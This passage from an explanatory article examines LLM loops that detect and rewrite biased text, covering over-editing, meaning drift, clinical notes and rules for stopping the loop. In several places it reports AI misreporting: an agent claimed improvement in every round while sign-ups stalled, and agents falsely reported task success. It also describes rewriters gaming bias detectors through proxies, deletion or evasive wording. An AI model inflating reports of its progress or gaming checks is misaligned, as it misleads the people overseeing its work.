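4. The program calculates the new score, and the auditor judges again. The loop allows up to five rewrites.

The table gives the percentage of 100 functions that counted as biased, first with an ordinary prompt and then after the loop.

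| Dataset | Attribute | Ordinary prompt | After the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | Sex | 21% | 0% |
| Income | Age | 99% | 47% |
| Income | Sex | 78% | 4% |
| Income | Race | 0% | 0% |
| Income | Region | 0% | 3% |
| Income | Marital status | 93% | 6% |
| Reoffending | Age | 82% | 4% |
| Reoffending | Sex | 74% | 1% |
| Reoffending | Race | 7% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues plot the average score in each round for the income functions but don't print the values. They describe a general decline with "some fluctuations" and no substantial increases. The largest reductions came in the early rounds, especially for sex and marital status. Results also varied a good deal between functions, so one function's score could rise while the average fell.

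Nearly half of the functions still counted as biased by age at the end. The auditor may have accepted them, since it did not have to apply the 10% threshold, or they may have reached the cap. The paper doesn't report how many functions fell into each group. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat age as less clear-cut than sex, which would be consistent with the auditor accepting age differences. A single prompt that named the protected attribute before GPT-4o wrote any code did better than the loop, with no biased functions for any attribute in the table.

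Unlike with a text detector, the refiner can't lower this test's score by changing only the wording, because renaming a variable or rewriting a comment doesn't change anybody's result. But the income data also records whether a person is a husband or a wife, and a function could use that in place of sex without affecting the score. A function that gave everyone the same answer would also get a perfect score of zero, even though it would be useless. Chen and colleagues leave testing fairness and usefulness together to future work.

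## What does repeated rewriting do to meaning and to neutral text?

A loop can lower a bias score and still damage the text, as STARDTOX did when its answers became less accurate. Much of the damage is *over-editing*, which is any change that wasn't needed to remove the bias, including any change to a sentence that was already neutral.

### Four ways to damage a sentence

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, had language models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024), in *MBIAS*, trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on pairs of biased and "benign" sentences. Their examples, some shortened here, include every kind of damage that matters for a detect-and-rewrite loop.

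| Damage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless rewording | Such coffee "may produce third-degree burns" in "about 12 to 15 seconds" | Such coffee "can cause" third-degree burns "within approximately 12 to 15 seconds" |
| A changed factual claim | Migrants usually "send most of their earnings back home" | Migrants "contribute to economic diversity" |
| Loss of a justified judgement | "Flagrant corruption is sickening" | "Corruption is a serious issue that can be detrimental to society" |
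| Loss of a group's identity | Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary organization in British Mandate of Palestine | Lehi, a paramilitary organization in British Mandate of Palestine |
| New material | "the noted photographer Mathew Brady" | The photographer Mathew Brady, "widely recognized for his contributions to photography" |

(Losing a judgement and losing an identity are the same kind of damage, since both remove something true because it sounds partisan.)

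The coffee sentence needed one correction because it called a newspaper article "excellent". The Wikipedia editor deleted that word and little else. GPT-4 also deleted it, but then reworded most of the rest of the sentence. The extra rewording does little harm to a reader, but somebody has to check every altered phrase, and in a loop the detector has to classify the new wording.

The sentence about migrants makes a sweeping generalisation about something people can measure, so a faithful rewrite might say "some migrants" or give a figure. The "benign" version mentions neither earnings nor home. GPT-4 wrote it, human reviewers approved such pairs, and Mistral-7B learned from them to remove bias by changing the subject. The trained model also turned a complaint that the US has "a seven-year-old as its President" into a remark about "a young leader", which replaced an insult about maturity with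 a statement about age. Evaluators gave that rewrite 4.3 out of 5 for keeping the content.

ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly flagged the original wording about Lehi as biased and suggested a replacement, although the group's Zionism was a plain fact. In the sentence about Brady, the editor only deleted "noted". GPT-4 also deleted it but added longer praise of him, so the sentence was still biased.

The *MBIAS* results also show that a standard for comparison is hard to find. An LLM judge marked about 18% of the human-approved rewrites as having lost information from the original. The trained model lost information in about 12% of its rewrites and left 9.5% of texts biased. The same model without that training, given two examples in its prompt, left only 6.6% biased but lost information in about 18%.

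### How GPT-4's edits differed from Wikipedia editors'

Ashkinaze and colleagues used models from early 2024 or before, so their numbers are out of date, but few studies compare a model's edits so closely with those of experienced editors.

The researchers first tested detection by having GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium each classify 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus under six prompts. Half the sentences came from before an editor's correction and half from after, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 58%, and the best prompt they found reached 64%. The models did worse on neutral sentences (53%) than on biased ones (63%). ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of sentences biased when its prompt had no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias.

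In one false positive, GPT-4 flagged a sentence for stating an opinion as fact, although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. A rewriter that removed "hypocrite" to clear the flag would misreport the advertisement.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences. One prompt asked directly for a neutral version, and another asked GPT-4 to criticise the sentence before revising it. Each prompt ran with and without instructions to change as few words as possible, which gave 800 rewrites. The researchers then compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editor had removed, ignoring common words such as "the".

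GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence, removing 5.8 and adding 8.0 on average. Editors changed about four and mostly cut, removing 2.4 and adding 1.4.

The researchers also showed 44 of the sentences to 147 US crowdworkers, each time with the editor's rewrite beside one of GPT-4's. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They judged that 34% of the rewrites from the critique prompt added information beyond what neutrality required, compared with 27% of those from the direct prompt and 28% of the editors'.

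The gap between 34% and 28% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crowdworkers' answers depended on what they were comparing. The editors' rewrites scored 33% when they appeared beside the critique versions and 23% beside the direct ones. In the direct comparison, the gap was about one point and not statistically significant. Two of the researchers also checked 48 rewrites and found needless additions in 14, mostly hedges and remarks about there being two sides, but no invented facts.

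Editors arguably should have made some of GPT-4's extra changes. An article said that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many health conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another, which both avoid the claim that the treatments work. A detector might still flag "claims" because it casts doubt on the clinic. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. GPT-4 replaced "gimmick" in an article about a wrestler, but that is the ordinary word for a performer's character in professional wrestling.

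The 37% figure somewhat overstates over-editing because it counts every departure from one editor's choices as a mistake. Differences between editors are less likely to explain the number of added words.

### Newer models still trade fidelity for neutrality

*Beyond Similarity* tested newer models on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had disputed on the site's neutrality noticeboard. An LLM judge decided whether each rewrite fixed the problem and scored how well it preserved the content. Two people checked 40 cases, and their scores ranked the main methods in the same order as the judge's did.

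| Rewriter | Guidance in the prompt | Problems fixed | Content preserved (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | None from the policy | 32.7% | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20 policy passages similar to the sentence | 60.8% | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Only the rules that apply to the sentence | 68.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | None from the policy | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | Only the rules that apply to the sentence | 64.5% | 3.70 |

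Qwen3-30B got a near-perfect preservation score because it fixed almost nothing, so preservation means little on its own. Part of the drop in the other rows is unavoidable, because an opinion stated as fact is part of the sentence's content as well as the problem to be fixed. But switching from similar passages to applicable rules fixed only about eight more of the 107 sentences, while the average preservation score fell by 0.31. The averages don't show whether that loss came from the eight sentences that needed a bigger change or from the others.

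All 107 sentences needed some correction. Radwan and colleagues tested UnBias-Plus, their toolkit of June 2026, on sentences that did not need any as well: 175 biased and 175 unbiased ones from the BABE news dataset. The smaller of their two models found more of the biased words, but the larger one did better on neutral text, according to GPT-4o-mini, which served as the judge:

| Score on the 175 unbiased sentences (higher is better, maximum 5) | Smaller model | Larger model |
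| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising that the sentence is unbiased | Mean 3.44, median 2 | Mean 4.16, median 5 |
| Avoiding needless edits | Mean 3.97, median 3 | Mean 4.44, median 5 |

These averages hide a large difference. If the median is 2 and the maximum is 5, the mean can't be much above 3.5. A mean of 3.44 is so close to this limit that nearly every sentence must have scored either 2 or 5. If $x$ is the share that scored 5, then

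$$5x + 2(1 - x) = 3.44$$

which gives $x = 0.48$. The scores for avoiding needless edits must be nearly all 3s and 5s for the same reason, and they also give about 48%. The smaller model therefore seems to have handled only about half of the neutral sentences correctly. If the judge scored the larger model in the same all-or-nothing way, both rows give 72%. The paper doesn't report these percentages, but the agreement between the two rows makes them fairly believable.

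By this calculation, the smaller model would needlessly flag or edit about 470 of 900 neutral sentences, and the larger one about 250. The larger model also scored slightly higher for removing bias (60.6% versus 57.5%), even though it marked fewer biased words. With only 175 biased sentences, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

Shaina Raza is the lead author on Dbias and the corresponding author on the UnBias-Plus paper. UnBias-Plus, the newer toolkit, makes a single pass and gives a reason for each phrase it marks, so people can inspect, contest and revise its suggestions. The paper calls it a "bias review assistant" and not "a final authority on neutrality or fairness". This is a sensible way to use both models, since they often seem to interfere with neutral text.

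### How small changes add up

Suppose a loop compares each new version only with the one before it. The following sequence is invented, but a cautious rewriter might take each step.

| Round | Text | What the step removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Soldiers massacred 40 villagers on Sunday. | |
| 1 | Soldiers killed 40 villagers on Sunday. | The judgement that it was a massacre |
| 2 | Forty villagers were killed by soldiers on Sunday. | The emphasis on the soldiers |
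| 3 | Forty villagers were killed on Sunday. | Who killed them |
| 4 | Forty villagers died on Sunday. | That anybody killed them |

A check that allows one small loss of meaning per round accepts every step. The last sentence no longer reports a crime, but most detectors would pass it because it is true and contains no loaded words.

The same thing happens with a numerical limit. Let $x_0$ be the original, $x_t$ the text after round $t$, and $d$ the edit distance in words. Then

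$$d(x_0, x_n) \le d(x_0, x_1) + d(x_1, x_2) + \dots + d(x_{n-1}, x_n)$$

A limit of five changed words per round allows up to 50 changed words over ten rounds. Measuring the limit against the original text instead keeps the total to five at most.

Semantic similarity to the original can fall quickly over repeated rewrites, even when each version stays close to the one before it. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two embeddings corresponds to an angle of about 18°. Five rounds of that size that all turn in the same direction add up to about 91°, which brings the similarity to the original down to roughly zero. If the directions are unrelated, the similarities roughly multiply, and $0.95^5$ is about 0.77. The changes can also cancel out, as they do when a model returns to its wording from two rounds earlier. Comparing only neighbouring versions doesn't show which of these has happened.

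Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured drift by comparing every version with the original. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B translated a news item from English to Thai and back 100 times. The item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the story was almost intact. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by round 100 the compensation had gone to a small car after an explosion.

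Translation through Thai is an extreme case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's factual accuracy on news articles fell by an average of 0.018 per round through Thai, compared with 0.004 through French. Rephrasing in English is closer to what a bias loop does. Models instructed to preserve the full meaning still lost facts steadily when rephrasing, with no clear levelling off after 100 rounds.

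In the translation tests, a temperature close to zero reduced the loss, with accuracy falling slightly in the first two rounds and then holding steady. Prompts that forbade additions and omissions also helped. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and bias loops rarely run for 100 rounds, so the study is better evidence of the direction of drift than of its likely size.

Larger and newer models drift as well. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. The table shows the percentage of content that survived for five of the 19 models.

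| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so testing a rewriter for one or two rounds may not show how it behaves in a longer loop. A bias loop with a current model would probably lose less per round, because replacing a loaded phrase is much easier than reorganising whole documents, as these tasks require, and because the leading laboratories have since released stronger models. But the errors Laban and colleagues found were often few and severe, which makes them easy to miss in an otherwise good text.

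### Clinical notes, where a lost fact can affect treatment

Doctors and nurses sometimes use stigmatising language in patient notes, writing for example that a patient is "noncompliant" or "claims" to be in pain. These notes are a good test of whether rewriting preserves meaning, because the next clinician relies on the facts in them.

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs of neutral and stigmatising phrases written for invented patients. In some pairs, both phrases give the same problem and cause and differ only in tone. In one pair, the stigmatising version says a patient is "intermittently noncompliant" with his diuretics because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and the neutral version says he has been unable to take them consistently because of difficulties getting there.

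Other pairs differ in substance:

- "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" corresponds to "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The neutral version changes how often this happens and leaves out that the patient runs out, which a doctor may need to know when planning the next prescription.
- "Poor effort" in a test of joint movement corresponds to movement "limited by discomfort". These are different explanations of the same result.
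- "Narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" corresponds to a statement that the patient has about 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids in the emergency department.

The researchers wrote the neutral notes first and then inserted the stigmatising language, so no rewriter produced these pairs. A loop would have to work in the opposite direction, and it could not replace "frequently" with "8 to 10" without checking the rest of the patient's record. A rewriter given only the sentence must either stay vague or invent a number.

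Huang and colleagues then tested nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, on treatment decisions. A single stigmatising sentence in a note made the models choose less intensive care. As one remedy, the researchers had each model rewrite the note in neutral language, with strict instructions to keep all the objective information, and then decide from the rewrite. This reduced the bias less than having the models reason for longer, which was itself only partly effective. The researchers suggest that the models are influenced by stigmatising language that they fail to identify.

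The rewriting itself had more favourable results in a smaller study by Zhihong Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tested ChatGPT on 140 notes from two hospitals. Columbia Nursing reports that the rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3 for being respectful and medically accurate, but that ChatGPT found only about half of the stigmatising language. A loop that used ChatGPT as the detector would leave much of that language in place.

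False positives are a particular danger here. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026), accuracy ranged from 56% on plan-of-care notes to 69% on notes by emergency providers. Mistakes were most common in long, dense notes, where the models mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness or adverse events for judgemental language. A loop with such a detector would therefore often send the rewriter notes that contained no stigma but many facts that could be lost.

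### Safeguards and what they cost

The program can cut out the marked phrase, ask the rewriter for a replacement and insert it, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Detect and Perturb*, He, Majumder and McAuley (2021) compared this with rewriting whole sentences. They tried to remove signs of an applicant's gender or nationality from reference letters for graduate school, then tested whether a classifier could still guess it. Overlap with the original is scored from 0 to 1.

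| Version | Gender guessed correctly | Overlap | Nationality guessed correctly (four groups) | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92% | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Marked words rewritten | 52% | 0.64 | 52% | 0.54 |
| Whole sentence rewritten | 50% | 0.08 | 25% | 0.07 |

For gender, editing the marked words hid the information almost as well and kept far more of the text. For nationality, the classifier was still right about half the time, presumably because unmarked words also gave clues. That is the cost of this safeguard: bias outside the marked words stays. (The whole-sentence rewrites were close to nonsense, which a modern model would avoid.)

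A replacement can also be wrong. When He and colleagues masked words without steering the model towards neutral ones, "lovely girl" became "young man". A list of approved replacements would prevent this, but it would handle only the phrases on the list. The research protocol *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a plan to compare such lists with language models.

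**Protecting quotations, names and numbers.** The program can replace quotations, names and numbers with placeholders before each rewrite and restore them afterwards. The rewriter then cannot change the mayor's quoted words or a dose. But the detector has to exempt protected quotations too, so an article can still be slanted through its choice of quotations. Placeholders also don't preserve what a name or number refers to. In the lorry story, the figure 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and finally to compensation.

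**Setting an edit budget.** MARS-Gov asks its rewriter for a minimal edit. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, uses a prompt that asks for as few changes as possible and also sets a maximum number of words. A word limit restrains additions, though it does nothing to stop a model from replacing every word. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results show what an instruction to make minimal changes can achieve:

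| Prompt | GPT-4's removals that editors also made | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 37% | 77% |
| Direct, with extra instructions to change little | 47% | 67% |
| Critique, then revise | 29% | 89% |
| Critique, then revise, with the same instructions | 36% | 82% |

The instructions reduced unnecessary removals, but GPT-4 also missed more of the words that editors had cut. Even under the strictest prompt, over half the words it removed were ones the editors had kept. A program can enforce a limit more reliably by counting the changes itself and rejecting any rewrite that exceeds it. The program has to count changes from the original text, because otherwise each round could make the full number of changes again. A small limit will block the rewrites that some biased sentences need, and it can still let the meaning change, since deleting the single word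 "not" reverses a sentence.

Comparing each rewrite with the original is the direct remedy for drift, and storing the first version takes almost no space. But the original is biased, so a good rewrite must differ from it. A similarity score falls when a rewrite removes "crushed a mob", just as it does when a rewrite loses a date. It can also miss serious errors. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. They found that general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in scores from checks built for each kind of document.

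A better comparison would start by listing the original's claims about who did what, when, how much and according to whom. Before any rewriting, a person or model would mark which of these are part of the bias, and the program would check that every other claim survives each round. The sequence about the soldiers would fail this check at round 3. The check requires extra model calls, and the model that extracts the claims can make mistakes.

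Justified judgements on such a list need particular care. *Beyond Similarity* discusses a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". The relevant rule covers disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, so the rewriter may need to say who uses the description instead of deleting it. Attribution keeps the information but requires a source. Without one, the rewriter may make up an attribution such as "critics say".

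**Refusing when no safe rewrite exists.** MARS-Gov and the prompt in *Beyond Similarity* both allow the rewriter to refuse, which protects the facts but leaves the bias. If the rewriter signals a refusal by returning the sentence unchanged, the program also needs separate labels for "already neutral" and "biased but not safely fixable". Sentences with the second label should go to a person.

People are an imperfect safeguard too. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted clinical notes with the versions clinicians finalised. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. The study counted terms from a list, so it cannot show how many of the additions also supplied a fact the draft had missed. But the clinicians were reviewing the drafts as part of their ordinary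 work, and reviewers asked specifically to look for bias and lost facts might do better.

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their Wikipedia work. Experienced editors had ways of making the output follow Wikipedia's policies. Newer editors tended to use the models to fill gaps in their own knowledge, so they lacked the skills to check the result.

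## What rule should end the loop?

Every extra round costs money, gives the detector another chance to pass biased text, and risks losing more of the meaning. Stopping too early leaves bias in place. Designers have used or proposed at least seven rules for ending a loop:

| Stop when | What the rule measures | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bias score is under a threshold | The detector's verdict on the current text | It accepts any bias that the detector misses |
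| The text improves on the last round | The direction of change | It accepts text that is still heavily biased |
| The loop reaches its cap | The number of rounds | It ignores the text |
| Edits stay small for several rounds | Whether the wording has settled | Biased wording can settle too |
| A quality score stops rising | Progress by a judge's standard | One noisy score can end the loop |
| The model declares that it has finished | The model's own assessment | Some models nearly always declare it and others almost never do |
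| A person approves the text | A reader's judgement | It is slow, and readers disagree |

### Score thresholds and improvement over the last round

*CRITIC* (2023) describes an early loop that used a threshold to reduce toxicity in text. The Perspective API scored each output, and the language model received the worst-scoring category as feedback, for example "39% toxicity of insult". The loop ended when overall toxicity fell below 10%, or after four rounds.

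A fixed threshold gives consistent verdicts only if the detector stays the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the Perspective API. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 changed the other way. A loop built on the API could have rewritten a text one year and passed the same text later, so its operators should record the detector's version with each verdict.

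A bias threshold also doesn't limit how much a rewrite can damage the meaning. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a detoxification loop with a second threshold for fidelity. After each rewrite, the program compares the new text with the original sentence using BERTScore, which estimates similarity from embeddings. The loop ends when both toxicity and fidelity are acceptable, or after three rounds.

Accepting any improvement over the last round, as Dbias does, is a much weaker rule. It also depends on recognising an improvement, which is harder than it sounds. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an AI agent repeatedly edited a web app's sign-up pages, and a simulation of users, which the agent could not reach, counted sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. A loop that relied on these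 claims accepted every change and finished 19% below the best version it had reached.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. It had the full text, the changes and its earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the text contained the evidence of success, it made no false acceptances. This was a small pilot, but the distinction matters for bias because a judge can find loaded wording in the text, while the evidence of a misleading omission is usually outside it.

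### Caps and small edits

A cap is the only rule in the table that always ends the loop, and several studies suggest setting it low. *GIER* (2025) reports five rounds of refinement on scientific claim-checking. The share of relevant evidence that the model cited rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. Precision fell steadily throughout. On a question-answering test, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models gained almost nothing from revising their own answers after the first pass, and recommends using independent attempts or outside checks instead. Neither task involved removing bias, but STARDTOX also made most of its progress in the first round. A cap of three or four rounds seems reasonable, especially since each further round makes a false pass more likely.

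A long document needs a cap on the whole process as well as on each sentence. Suppose a consistency check reopens sentence 9 because sentence 3 now uses a different name for the same group, and the change to sentence 9 then reopens sentence 3. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, point out that two steps can reopen each other forever if each has its own allowance of repairs. They prove that a single shared limit of $R$ repairs prevents this, with a maximum number of attempts of

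$$(R+1)\sum_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the number of attempts allowed for step $i$. For 40 sentences with three attempts each and $R = 2$, that is 360 attempts, so an operator can work out the worst-case cost before starting.

Stopping after several rounds of small edits can save some of those attempts. Wu and colleagues recommend this rule based on their experiment with GPT-5.5 and research abstracts. They also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first and final versions of ten abstracts, and it picked the final version every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average score for unnecessary change rose from 1.0 for the originals to 1.5 after one round and 1.6 after ten. Most of the unnecessary change therefore came in the first round, before this rule could end the loop.

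Meeting the rule is a good reason to stop the loop but not to accept the text, because a text can stop changing while it is still biased. The threshold also allows more change in longer texts. In an 800-word article, an edit distance of 2% is about 16 words, which is enough to add or remove several loaded phrases in a round that still meets the rule.

### Testing several rules on the same drafts

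Shrivastava compared stopping rules in a loop where a writer drafts an answer and a critic suggests changes. From the second draft on, the full system checks four conditions in this order:

1. The critic's feedback begins with "APPROVED".
2. The meaning has changed very little in each of the last two rounds. The program measures this as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of successive drafts, and both distances must be below 0.06.
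3. The quality score is no higher than in the previous round. An LLM judge produces this score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the sources.
4. The loop has reached its cap of six rounds.

The program stops at the first condition that holds. The proof that it must stop is short. The round number goes up by exactly one each time, and no setting can switch off the fourth condition, so the loop ends by round six whatever the models write. (This assumes that every call to a model returns something, so a real program also needs a time limit.)

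The test used the 60 questions mentioned earlier, from the HotpotQA dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B as writer, critic and judge. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question and applied every rule to the same drafts, so random differences in the writing could not favour any rule. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which gave an average quality score of 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality |
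| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the first draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop on small changes in meaning | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best draft in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping when the meaning changed little between drafts saved 38% of the tokens at similar quality. The full system stopped even earlier but used 129% more tokens than the six-round baseline, because the judge had to score every draft. The critic almost never approved a draft. Returning the first draft was the simplest rule and used the fewest tokens. It also had the highest average quality of any practical rule, although that advantage could be due to chance.

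In one of Shrivastava's examples, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer is no. Over four rounds, the answer grew from 16 words to 162, while its quality score went from 0.54 to 0.62, 0.64 and back to 0.62. The program then stopped because the meaning had stopped changing, and it returned the fourth draft even though the third had scored slightly higher.

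The gain of 0.115 from choosing in hindsight suggests that there is often a better draft that none of the rules selects. Part of the gain is probably noise, because the best draft was chosen and evaluated using the same scores. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still exceed the last draft's score by about 0.11 on average.

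The task was question answering, so not all of this applies to removing bias. Many of the questions needed only one draft, but a bias loop starts with a biased text, which needs at least one rewrite. Checking every round can also take little compute if the detector is a small classifier. The threshold of 0.06 might be too loose, since replacing "crushed a mob" in a long article may barely change its embedding. A loop could then stop while it was still removing loaded phrases.

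### When another round is worth its cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the choice as a balance between quality and money. Let $x$ be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, $\beta$ the value of raising the score from 0 to 1, and $c$ the cost of a round. The program always keeps the best version, so $x$ never falls. Their result implies that it should stop when

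$$\beta \cdot E[\text{gain from one more round} \mid x] \le c$$

The proof requires that a better text in one round never predicts a worse one in the next, and that expected gains shrink as the score rises. Under these conditions, the best policy uses the same threshold for $x$ in every round, and the threshold is higher when quality matters more. For example, a round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent in the tests. If a perfect score were worth a dollar more than a score of zero, another round would be worthwhile if the expected gain exceeded 0.01.

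Hammar and colleagues used 50 programming tasks to estimate the gains and tested the policy on 50 others. The policy did better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values of $\beta$ they tried. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

Two of their assumptions fail in a bias loop. They scored programs by running them, so a higher score meant a better program, but a bias score can improve because the rewriter has found wording that the detector misses. Repeated failures on a sentence are also a reason to expect less from another round, but the current score doesn't record them. The stopping rule should count likely damage to the meaning, as well as the price, against another round.

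### Letting the model say it has finished

The simplest rule to build is to tell the model to stop when no further change would help. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how much this rule's effect depends on the model. Six models each started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In each round, a model drafted a new prompt for itself, tried it in test conversations, then either adopted a new version or declared itself finished. Each model had nine runs, usually with a limit of 20 rounds.

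| Model | Runs in which it declared it had finished | Average number of versions adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18.0 |

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop. It described one late version as adding "comprehensive crisis de-escalation frameworks". To check whether such changes helped, Stroganov used the prompts from before and after a change to answer the model's own test questions, then had the same model compare the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. In all 20 comparisons, GPT-4o changed its choice when the order of the answers was reversed, so there was no detectable progress.

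The instructions also mattered. Models declared themselves finished in 83% of runs with no assigned goal, but in only 39% when the goal was to improve. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and editing their own instructions is a very different task from removing bias, so the percentages don't predict how often a bias loop would end. But the results do show that replacing the model can completely change when a loop stops, even with the same prompt.

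Models can also stop too soon. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model speeds up programs in a loop and issues a command to stop when it sees nothing more to try. It often stopped too early, after one large gain or several failures. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), models controlled agents in simulated physical environments. The agent had made no progress in 65% to 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, so a little more work may not be enough to correct a false report.

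### Approval by a person

Radwan et al. and Miao et al. both leave the final decision to people. For government documents, these could be lawyers, policy officers or ethics reviewers. UnBias-Plus lists each suggested replacement separately, so a reviewer can object to one change without rejecting the rest.

People also make mistakes and disagree, as BABE's experts often did. But people can notice a missing source or a changed fact, which the detector was not built to find. A reviewer who sees only the texts that failed the detector will miss any biased texts that passed, so some of the passing texts need review too. The program also needs a way to wait for a reviewer's answer, and it should not treat silence as approval.

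### Stopping is different from accepting

A loop that reaches its cap has stopped, but the text may be as biased as it was at the start. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this distinction into their design for AI agents by giving a loop five possible endings:

- **Done:** the checker passed the result.
- **Halt:** the attempts ran out without a pass.
- **Pause:** the loop is waiting for somebody's approval.
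- **Killed:** somebody shut it down.
- **Error:** the checker could not reach a verdict.

Bhardwaj and colleagues write, "Only DONE asserts anything about the artifact." The "error" ending matters because a carelessly written program could treat a failed detector call as a finding of no bias.

A loop can wrongly report that it is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe checks that pass because the thing they examine is missing. For example, a rewriter could satisfy a simple bias detector by deleting the whole text, since an empty text contains no loaded words. They found 47 checks with this kind of flaw in their own published collection of loops, all of which had already passed review. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged results in the test set, but they accepted 23.3% of damaged results when the team introduced new kinds of damage.

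Requiring a text to pass several checks helps. A second check can only reject texts that the first would accept, so it can't increase false acceptances on any one version. In a loop, however, each extra rejection leads to another attempt, and one of those attempts may pass every check while still being biased. The cap on attempts limits how often this can happen.

When the attempts run out, the program can do one of three things:

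If no version passes, the program can return the best one. This suits low-stakes text, where a partial improvement is useful. The best version should be the one with the lowest bias score among those that kept the facts, and the program should report that the text did not pass.

Returning the original with a warning is safer when a changed fact could do harm, as in a clinical note, or when the flagged words belong to a quotation. The reader still sees the biased wording but knows it was flagged.

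**Referring the text to a person** is the best choice when leftover bias and a bad edit would both be harmful, or when the checks disagree. The reviewer should see the original, the attempted rewrites and the reason for each rejection.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed bias and a needless edit as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the detector's score $p$ is an accurate probability that a text is biased. Leaving the text alone has an expected cost of $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$, and rewriting it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{edit}}$ if the rewriter always succeeds on biased text. Rewriting is the better choice when

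$$p > \frac{C_{\text{edit}}}{C_{\text{edit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

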